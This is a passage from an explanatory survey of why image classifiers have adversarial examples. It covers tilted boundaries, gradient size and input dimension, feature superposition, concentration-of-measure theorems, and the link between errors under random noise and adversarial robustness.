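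(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)],

where r is the standard deviation of the data in the direction of the tilt divided by the standard deviation in the untilted direction. With r = 0.001, moving from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages. Two classifiers can thus have almost the same test error and very different robustness.

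Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting causes this tilt. In their experiments on 3s and 7s, they varied the SVM's regularisation, which limits how closely it can fit the training data. The tilt was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and about 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. With weak regularisation, the training error approached zero, the test error rose, and the perturbations became faint and noisy like GoogLeNet's. They conjectured that deep networks overfit through a nonlinear version of tilting, but their mathematics and experiments covered only linear classifiers.

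One of their own results weakens the link between tilt and overfitting. When they rescaled the pixels to equal variance before training, test error improved slightly, to 1.2%, while the tilt rose to about 86°. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which is hard to explain if the tilt comes from fitting chance features of one half. This objection may not rule out tilt itself, because both halves vary little in the same directions. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training works by removing tilt along such directions.

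### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Each switch starts a new linear region with a new gradient. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gave an algorithm that finds every such switch along a straight line, and applied it to lines from test images to their FGSM-perturbed versions.

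The lines between images and their adversarial counterparts crossed many linear regions, which rules out the version of the linear hypothesis in which the two share a single region. These lines also tended to cross more regions than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of comparisons on normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76.

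Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that a linear approximation can be useful across more than one region, since a line could cross hundreds of regions with almost the same gradient. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This is serious evidence against a second version of the hypothesis, in which the gradient at the image accurately predicts how much the output will change.

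A weaker version of the linear explanation still holds: the gradient at the image gives a direction that raises the loss enough to cause an error. This can be true even when the linear estimate of the loss is inaccurate. If the gradient grew along that direction without turning much, the estimate would be far too low, and the attack would do more damage than predicted. The success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) against undefended networks directly supports this weaker version.

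Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines. The more robust networks were therefore more linear, which seems to conflict with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The two findings are compatible if vulnerability depends more on how steep a function is than on how straight it is, since a function that barely changes is also close to linear.

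### Gradient size and the number of pixels

If the linear estimate of the loss holds, networks with larger input gradients should be more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, some with a direct penalty on large gradients and others with adversarial training, and attacked them all with PGD. Vulnerability followed the average gradient size almost exactly, whatever the training method. PGD can exploit curvature as well as slope, so this suggests that slope accounts for most of the vulnerability. However, the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear estimate is most accurate for small changes.

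Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the argument from dimension. Before training, designers usually set a unit's weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An attack on one such unit changes its output by about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d. The effect therefore grows with the square root of the number of inputs, more slowly than Goodfellow's team had suggested. Weights of size 1/d would stop the growth, but they would also make the signal fade before it reached the output of a deep network. Simon-Gabriel's team proved the √d rule for untrained ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

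They then tested whether the rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with them. Copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks, not the images.

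A classifier could avoid this growth by dividing each original weight equally among the copies of its pixel. In the largest images, which have 64 copies of each pixel, every copy would get 1/64 of the weight, and both the score and the effect of an attack would stay the same. Random initial weights shrink only to about 1/8 of their original size, so an attack has about eight times the effect. Tanay and Griffin may have seen no effect of image size because their regularised SVM learned smooth weights that followed the shape of the digits. Adversarial training also weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

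Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the difference was greater for larger images. They suggested that away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to resemble those it had before training. They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve test accuracy, but severely reduced robustness.

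### Networks that have learned nothing

Several theorems show that a gradient step can reverse the answer of a network with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers fully connected networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) covers two-layer networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to deeper networks with other types of unit. The 2022 paper notes that geometric arguments about high-dimensional space can explain why adversarial examples are so common, but not why a method as simple as FGSM finds them.

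Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for the convolutional networks commonly used on images. They considered a random network that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, and an input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step reverses the sign, and the ℓ2 length of the step needed does not grow with the number of entries. An input with N entries, most of them well away from zero, has a length of about √N, so the step is about 1/√N of that length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. In general, no method can succeed with a step of a smaller order, because even a random linear classifier requires one this large.

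A simplified form of the proof, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, combines three facts that hold with high probability:

1. The output at the original input is at most a in size.
2. The gradient there has length at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following the gradient moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output passes zero and the answer changes. The third fact is a form of near-linearity, and the argument proves that, for these networks, the gradient stays useful over the length of an attack.

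The result requires a fixed number of layers, limits on their width and a large enough input. It also requires smooth units, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for ReLU networks. More importantly, a random network has learned nothing, so reversing its answer shows sensitivity rather than a failure to recognise something. The theorem proves that this sensitivity can arise without overfitting or any learned pattern, but because training changes the weights, it does not prove that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason. The best evidence for a connection is the √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still found after training.

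### Features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation starts from how trained networks store information. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that a feature, such as the presence of fur, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A space with m dimensions has at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than m features if it uses directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition.

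The overlap causes interference. If three features are stored in a plane with their directions 120° apart, raising one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. This does little harm on natural images, since only a few features are active at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that networks can learn thresholds that suppress small false readings. But the mathematics behind such storage guarantees recovery only under random conditions, and an attacker can choose many small changes whose interference all pushes in the same direction.

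Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in 2025. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions and then picks a class. The correct class is easy to recalculate after an attack, so the team could exclude any change to the input that altered it.

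PGD's perturbations closely matched the best direction the team had derived from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. A gradient attack should find this direction, because in a linear network it is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A more informative test removed the superposition by setting m equal to k. The network then gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested.

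Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Goodfellow's team had attributed transfer to similar linear weights. Stevinson and colleagues agree that linearity lets a gradient attack work, but argue that the arrangement of features determines which directions a network is sensitive to.

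Stevinson and colleagues looked for evidence in real images by training vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrowed layer just before the final classification. They used the overlaps between class directions in that layer to predict how an attack from one class to another would shift the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Two dimensions are very few for ten classes, and accuracy on unperturbed images was only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for ten dimensions. The pattern also appeared without a deliberately narrow layer. Increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

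These correlations describe the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, even though overlap in the final layer predicted little about those attacks. They must have exploited something else, possibly interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

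## Does any test error at all make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Near-linearity, tilted boundaries and overlapping features are all properties of a classifier, so a better classifier might lack them. In 2018 several groups argued that the data may be the cause of adversarial examples instead. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all inputs can lie close to a set that contains only a small share of them, whatever the set's shape. If this holds for natural images, any classifier that gets a small share of them wrong must have an error near almost every image.

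### A small cap on a large sphere

Mathematicians call this property concentration of measure, and their standard example is the surface of a sphere. If we pick a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call "up".

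Suppose a classifier on the unit sphere in n = 500 dimensions is wrong on a cap around the north pole that covers 0.1% of the surface. When n is large, the height of a random point roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. A normal variable has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its mean by more than 3.09 standard deviations, so the cap begins at a height of about 3.09/√500 ≈ 0.14. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is about 0.14 from an error. Two random points are about ten times as far apart, at 1.41, because they are almost at right angles to each other. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap with the same share of the surface begins at a height of 0.998, and a point on the equator is 1.37 away from it.

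A single cap is the best arrangement for the classifier. By an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how small the neighbourhood of a set can be, no other error set of the same size has a greater average distance from a random point. Scattering the errors in patches only brings them closer to more of the sphere. For an error rate μ, the largest possible average distance to an error is therefore about

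Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. This distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. In 500 dimensions it is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so doubling the distance takes a 10,000-fold reduction in errors.

### The two-sphere experiments

Gilmer and colleagues built the synthetic dataset for their proof from two spheres centred on the origin, usually in 500 dimensions. Points in one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 and points in the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The label depends only on a point's distance from the centre, so a perfect classifier exists. They attacked with PGD, projecting each step back onto the original point's sphere. An altered point therefore kept its correct label and was as natural as any other point in the data.

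Their first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and was trained on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.23, so even errors too rare to appear in a large test can be near almost every point on the sphere. In fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although this doesn't prove that there were none.

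A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its hidden layer squares its inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which in suitably rotated coordinates has the equation

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + aₙzₙ² = 1.

The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in that range, so the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but more than half of its coefficients were out of range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the sum depends on the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large are offset by smaller ones. An attacker can shift a point on the inner sphere towards the axes whose coefficients are too large until the sum exceeds 1.

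Training could even create such errors. When Gilmer's team started the network with weights that made no errors, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, even though the average loss kept falling. Training minimised only the average loss, which can fall while the worst-case loss rises.

The team then trained 60 networks, using three designs and five training set sizes, with four random starts for each combination. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million weights. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the theorem allows. A few networks appeared to exceed the maximum slightly, which Gilmer and colleagues attributed to measurement noise, since PGD can miss the closest error.

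They concluded that on this dataset the only way to make adversarial examples rarer is to reduce generalisation error. They also concluded that adversarial examples have no distinguishing feature that a defence could detect, because most of the classifier's errors, whether or not an attack found them, lie close to correctly classified points.

### Theorems that start from test error

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any data distribution and any measure of distance. Let κ(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. The data are concentrated if κ(b) is tiny even for small b. The paper proves that if a classifier's error rate is greater than κ(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error.

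The proof is by contradiction. Suppose at least half of the inputs are "safe", meaning further than b from every error. By the definition of κ, at most a share κ(b) of inputs can lie further than b from this safe set. Every error lies further than b from it, so the error rate is at most κ(b), which contradicts the assumption that the error rate is greater than κ(b). Applying the definition again extends the result from half of the inputs to nearly all of them. If the attacker can move an additional distance b₂, the share still out of reach is at most κ(b₂).

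In a simple example, each input has 3,072 values, all drawn independently, and distance is the number of values changed. An inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues cite then implies that if a classifier has an error rate of 1%, an attacker can reach an error from 99% of inputs by changing about 170 values, or 5.5%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this figure doesn't apply to CIFAR images. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated.

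Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, treated each class separately. He assumed that the inputs in a class satisfy a transport inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn the class's distribution into another one, depending on how much the two differ. Normal distributions satisfy it, as do uniform distributions on spheres, and so do smooth transformations of either. A parameter σ measures the natural spread of the class. If the classifier's error rate on the class is μ, the critical budget is

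σ√(2 ln(1/μ)).

Beyond this budget, robust accuracy must fall at least as fast as the tail of a normal distribution. At an error rate of 1%, the critical budget is about 3σ. The result for the two spheres is a special case, because a sphere of radius 1 has σ = 1/√(n − 1).

Dohmatob also stated a version for ℓ∞ budgets, with a critical budget √n times smaller, but it cannot hold for every classifier. Suppose each of the n input values is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier errs exactly when the first value exceeds 2.33. Its error rate is 1%, but an attacker starting from a typical input must raise the first value by about 2.33, however large n is. So for the ℓ∞ budgets most common in practice, concentration gives much weaker guarantees than Dohmatob's formula suggests.

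### Theorems that need no test error

Other proofs start from the fact that a classifier must divide its inputs among several labels. In concentrated data, most inputs lie close to a boundary between labels, wherever the boundaries are. These results hold even for a classifier that makes no errors on natural data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator takes d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into a picture, as some neural networks do. Suppose that moving the d numbers by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt, and that no label covers more than half of the pictures. Then the share of pictures whose label some perturbation of ℓ2 size η can change is at least

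1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to the same average length as the random inputs, that length is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2 is then 20% of a picture's length when d = 100, but only 2% when d = 10,000. The more independent ways the pictures can vary, the smaller the change an attacker needs relative to their length. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many of these perturbations. This offers an explanation of transfer that doesn't depend on how either network works.

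Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made no assumption about a generator. They treated an image as a point in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assumed that the probability density of each class has an upper limit U, where U = 1 means that the class fills the cube evenly. If the classifier gives the class's label to at most half of the cube, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label, with probability at least

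1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1 this is 99.97%, and an ε of 1 is small, since opposite corners of a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 55 apart. But the guarantee depends heavily on U. If the images of a class used only half of each pixel's range, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, while the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Real images occupy far less of the cube than in this example, because neighbouring pixels are so alike.

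Shafahi and colleagues use "concentrated" in a different sense from "concentration of measure". They call a class concentrated when its images are packed into a small part of the cube, which makes U large and weakens the guarantee that adversarial examples exist. Concentration of measure makes robustness harder to achieve, because any sizeable set of inputs is close to almost all the others.

Results of this kind prove that a small change to the input can alter the classifier's answer, but the new answer isn't necessarily wrong. A perfect classifier changes its answer exactly where the true class changes. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) groups definitions of adversarial examples by what the classifier's answer on the altered input must differ from, and recommends counting an attack as successful only if that answer is wrong. Mahloujifar's theorem uses this definition. The theorems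 of Fawzi's and Shafahi's teams imply adversarial examples under it only if the small change leaves the true label the same.

An isoperimetric inequality can also apply to the network rather than the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses one for the group of rotations to prove that random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples. Unlike Daniely and Shacham's earlier result for fully connected networks, this one does not limit the width of the layers. Both results cover only untrained networks.

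### Does a larger image make the limit worse?

Shafahi and colleagues showed that having more pixels doesn't by itself make images harder to defend, even though √n appears in the formula for the sphere. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the ℓ2 length of the image. Doubling the width and height doubles both this length and the perturbation an attacker needs against the best possible classifier.

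Networks with ordinary training became more vulnerable on the larger digits, as Simon-Gabriel's team also found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training, however, the robustness curves widened by a factor of two with each doubling in image size, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier, so the extra vulnerability came from ordinary training.

The content of the images mattered more than their size. Shafahi's team compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST, which has the same number of classes, after enlarging the MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels so that the datasets had nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The team attributes this partly to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class more widely and lowers U. They call the question in their paper's title ill-posed,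 because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

### Do natural images concentrate enough?

Indirect evidence on this point is weak. Dohmatob attacked a small MNIST network with 98% accuracy and found that its accuracy fell slowly until ε passed a threshold, then steeply, as his theorem predicts. He took this as a sign that MNIST may be concentrated. But accuracy would fall in the same way for any network whose decision boundary lies at a similar distance from most images, whether or not the data are concentrated.

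A more direct test is to look for a counterexample, which would be a set that contains, say, 1% of the images but lies far from most of the others. If one exists, a classifier with 1% error need not have errors any closer than that. Gilmer and colleagues found such a set for MNIST by cutting off 1% of the digits with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate. Unlike points on the sphere, the digits vary mostly along about 100 directions, so a small set can still lie far away along one of them.

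*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this search into a general method whose estimate provably approaches the true value as the number of samples and the complexity of the candidate sets grow. In most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks of the time had far higher robust error than concentration required. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the method found a set of inputs that would give a robust error of 18.1% if a classifier got exactly those inputs wrong.

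Two years later, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reported a better set, which lowered the figure to 6.3% for the same minimum error rate. In every setting tested, the robust error that concentration required was barely above the ordinary error rate, and robust error can never be lower than ordinary error. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has an ordinary error of about 13% and a robust error of about 56% at this budget. On these estimates, concentration explains very little of the difference. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes that the improved estimates widened the gap between the theoretical limit and what the best networks achieve.

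A weakness of these estimates is that the search can count any convenient set of images as errors. Building the corresponding classifier would require knowing every image's true label and deliberately misclassifying the chosen ones. The 2021 measurements don't address whether a network could learn such a classifier from data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a limit calculated without the labels is unrealistic. If learned classifiers err mainly on images whose labels are ambiguous, for instance, their error sets can't take the most favourable shape, and the achievable robustness may be lower than 93.7%.

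On the two spheres, any appreciable test error puts an error near almost every point. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, show that an error set of realistic size could lie much further from most images than the errors of trained networks do. Concentration of measure alone therefore does not explain most of the vulnerability on these datasets, which must come from something about the networks or their training.

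Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for at least a quarter of its images, a perturbation of no more than 10% of the image's length could change any classifier's answer. An ordinary network changed its answer on a quarter of the images under perturbations of 0.02%, which is 500 times smaller than the calculated limit. An adversarially trained network did so under perturbations of 0.2%, which is 50 times smaller. The team acknowledges that part of the gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness.

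### Human vision and adversarial training

People misclassify some images too, yet a change of 8 levels in each colour value rarely misleads them. The theorems apply to any rule for assigning labels, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore infer that if people do resist small perturbations, a smooth generator with very many dimensions cannot be an accurate model of natural images. Their own generator is consistent with human robustness, because people could resist every change smaller than 10% of an image's length without contradicting the theorems. Alternatively, people may have adversarial examples that nobody has found, since no one can calculate the input gradient of a human visual system. The CIFAR-10 measurements make the first explanation more plausible, because they suggest that such examples are avoidable on natural images.

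Adversarial training also seems to show that robustness does not depend on test error alone. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues compared their ordinary network with the adversarially trained one from Mądry's team. The adversarially trained network had a higher test error (1.4% against 0.7%), but its average distance to the nearest error was 5.0, against 1.3 for the ordinary network. The figure of 5.0 is probably somewhat too high, since an attack can miss the nearest error, but the difference is large.

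These results are consistent because the theorems set only a maximum distance to the nearest error for a given error rate. The networks trained on the two spheres were already near that maximum, so they could increase the distance only by making fewer errors. The ordinary MNIST network's distance was about a fifth of what Gilmer's counterexample shows is possible, so training could move its errors further away even as they became slightly more common. Ford and colleagues point out that the geometry the theorems require holds exactly for one kind of image, a photograph with Gaussian noise added, and they found that trained networks were close to the theoretical limit on these images.

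## Do errors under random noise predict adversarial examples?

Adding Gaussian noise to an image means adding to every colour value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A network's corruption robustness is its accuracy on images altered at random by noise, blur, fog or a change of contrast. Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are about as close to an image as we would expect from the network's error rate under noise. If they are right, we don't need a separate explanation for why adversarial examples are so close.

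### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image x₀ correctly, and its decision boundary, which is a plane, lies at an ℓ2 distance d from x₀. Noise moves the image in every direction at once, but only movement at right angles to the plane brings it closer to the boundary. This part of the movement follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A noisy copy is an error if the movement towards the plane exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

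d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford's team works through an example in which the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and the error rate under noise is μ = 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that gets 99% of the noisy copies right therefore has an error about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

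Fawzi (2015) had already proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that this ratio grows with √n for linear classifiers, and suggested that this was why noise was harmless in the experiments by Szegedy's team. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the analysis to curved boundaries and found that a network whose boundary curves only slightly can resist noise but still be vulnerable to attacks.

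The formula also implies that a robust classifier must make very few errors under noise. For a flat boundary to be 5 units away, the error rate under noise with σ = 0.6 would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵. Yet Ford and colleagues found that changes of less than 5 units to ImageNet photographs are almost invisible.

### How well does the formula fit trained networks?

Ford's team tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the unperturbed image. If the boundary were flat, that error would be 2.33σ from the image. Most results were close to this prediction, both for ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than expected.

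Each point in this comparison was a median over 50 images, so the formula may be much less accurate for a single image. An ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen label found an error at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

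*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Ford's team. Sutton's team trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They then added 2,000 random perturbations, each up to five times as large as the successful attack, separately to each of these images. For 97% of these images, none of the perturbations caused an error. They concluded that random noise is an inefficient way to detect adversarial examples.

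The two results are compatible because they involve noise of different sizes. With a flat boundary, a CIFAR-10 network reaches a 1% error rate only when the noise is about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph the figure is 167 times. Sutton and colleagues went no higher than ten times. They also proved that if a flat boundary is at distance d, a random perturbation of length up to r crosses it with probability at most

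½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and r = 5d, this probability is about 3 in 10²⁸. For r = 10d it is about one in ten million, so 2,000 attempts should produce an error on no more than one image in 5,000. In the experiment, they produced an error on 41% of images. Either the attack had missed closer errors, or the boundary curved towards the image. Noise can help to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but only if it is strong enough to cause errors at a measurable rate.

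### A limit for noisy images

The formula's fit to networks is an empirical finding, and the formula can fail for error sets of some shapes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly the images more than 5.71 from x₀. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are errors, as in the worked example, but the nearest error to x₀ is 5.71 away instead of 0.23.

For the noisy copies themselves there is a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, then the share that lie within a distance ε of an error is at least

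Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

This holds for every classifier. The expression equals one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within that distance of an error. The distance is the same as in the linear case because, among error sets with the same μ, a half-space (the region on one side of a plane) has the fewest noisy copies near it, like the single cap on the sphere. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

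The inequality limits how far noisy images are from errors, not how far clean images are. The classifier that errs only at distances beyond 5.71 from the clean image x₀ satisfies it, because a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x₀ and therefore only 0.17 from an error, while x₀ itself is at least 5.71 from any error.

Ford and colleagues found that five trained networks came close to this limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy and recorded the median distance to an error. As on the two spheres, the networks could gain little robustness around noisy images except by making fewer errors. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's errors lay further from noisy images mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

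The error rate in this argument is measured on noisy images, so it is generalisation error in the usual sense only if the network was trained on noisy images. An ordinary network may be right on 95% of clean test images and do badly on noisy ones, which come from a different distribution. Ford's result links adversarial examples to errors on the noisy distribution.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

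If both kinds of robustness depend on the distance to the same boundary, training for one should improve the other. Ford's team compared three CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially by Mądry's team, and one trained with Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.1. The table gives their accuracy on several corruptions from a standard benchmark, averaged over five levels of severity. The overall figure leaves out Gaussian noise.

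| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Overall | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training helped against noise and most kinds of blur, even though the only perturbations used in training were adversarial. Noise training gave some resistance to small attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Both methods reduced accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. At the most severe change of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise training.

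*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail. Noise contains a larger share of high frequencies than natural photographs do, and blur mostly removes them. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both appear to make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones.

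To test this, Yin's team added noise restricted to a band of frequencies. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others, while in the high bands it did far worse. Under this explanation, training on noise with the same frequency content as fog should also have helped with fog, but accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Frequency therefore accounts for at most part of the pattern. AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations chosen to improve clean accuracy, raised accuracy on nearly all the corruptions.

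Testing accuracy in random noise is also an easy way to check a proposed defence, because it requires no gradient. Ford's team tested several published ImageNet defences already known to work only by gradient masking, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

Low error in noise is itself hard to achieve. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25 the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The errors were spread over many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, which means that, if the decision boundary is flat, there is an error within a distance of 0.31 of each of those images. *Algorithms for Adversarially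 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that for some classes of problem, robustness to all but a small share of random perturbations takes no more data than ordinary learning, whereas worst-case robustness can take arbitrarily more. The gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that for natural images, even robustness to random noise may take more data than ordinary learning.

### The exception on MNIST

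The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's team resists small attacks but is less accurate than an ordinary network on noisy images. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

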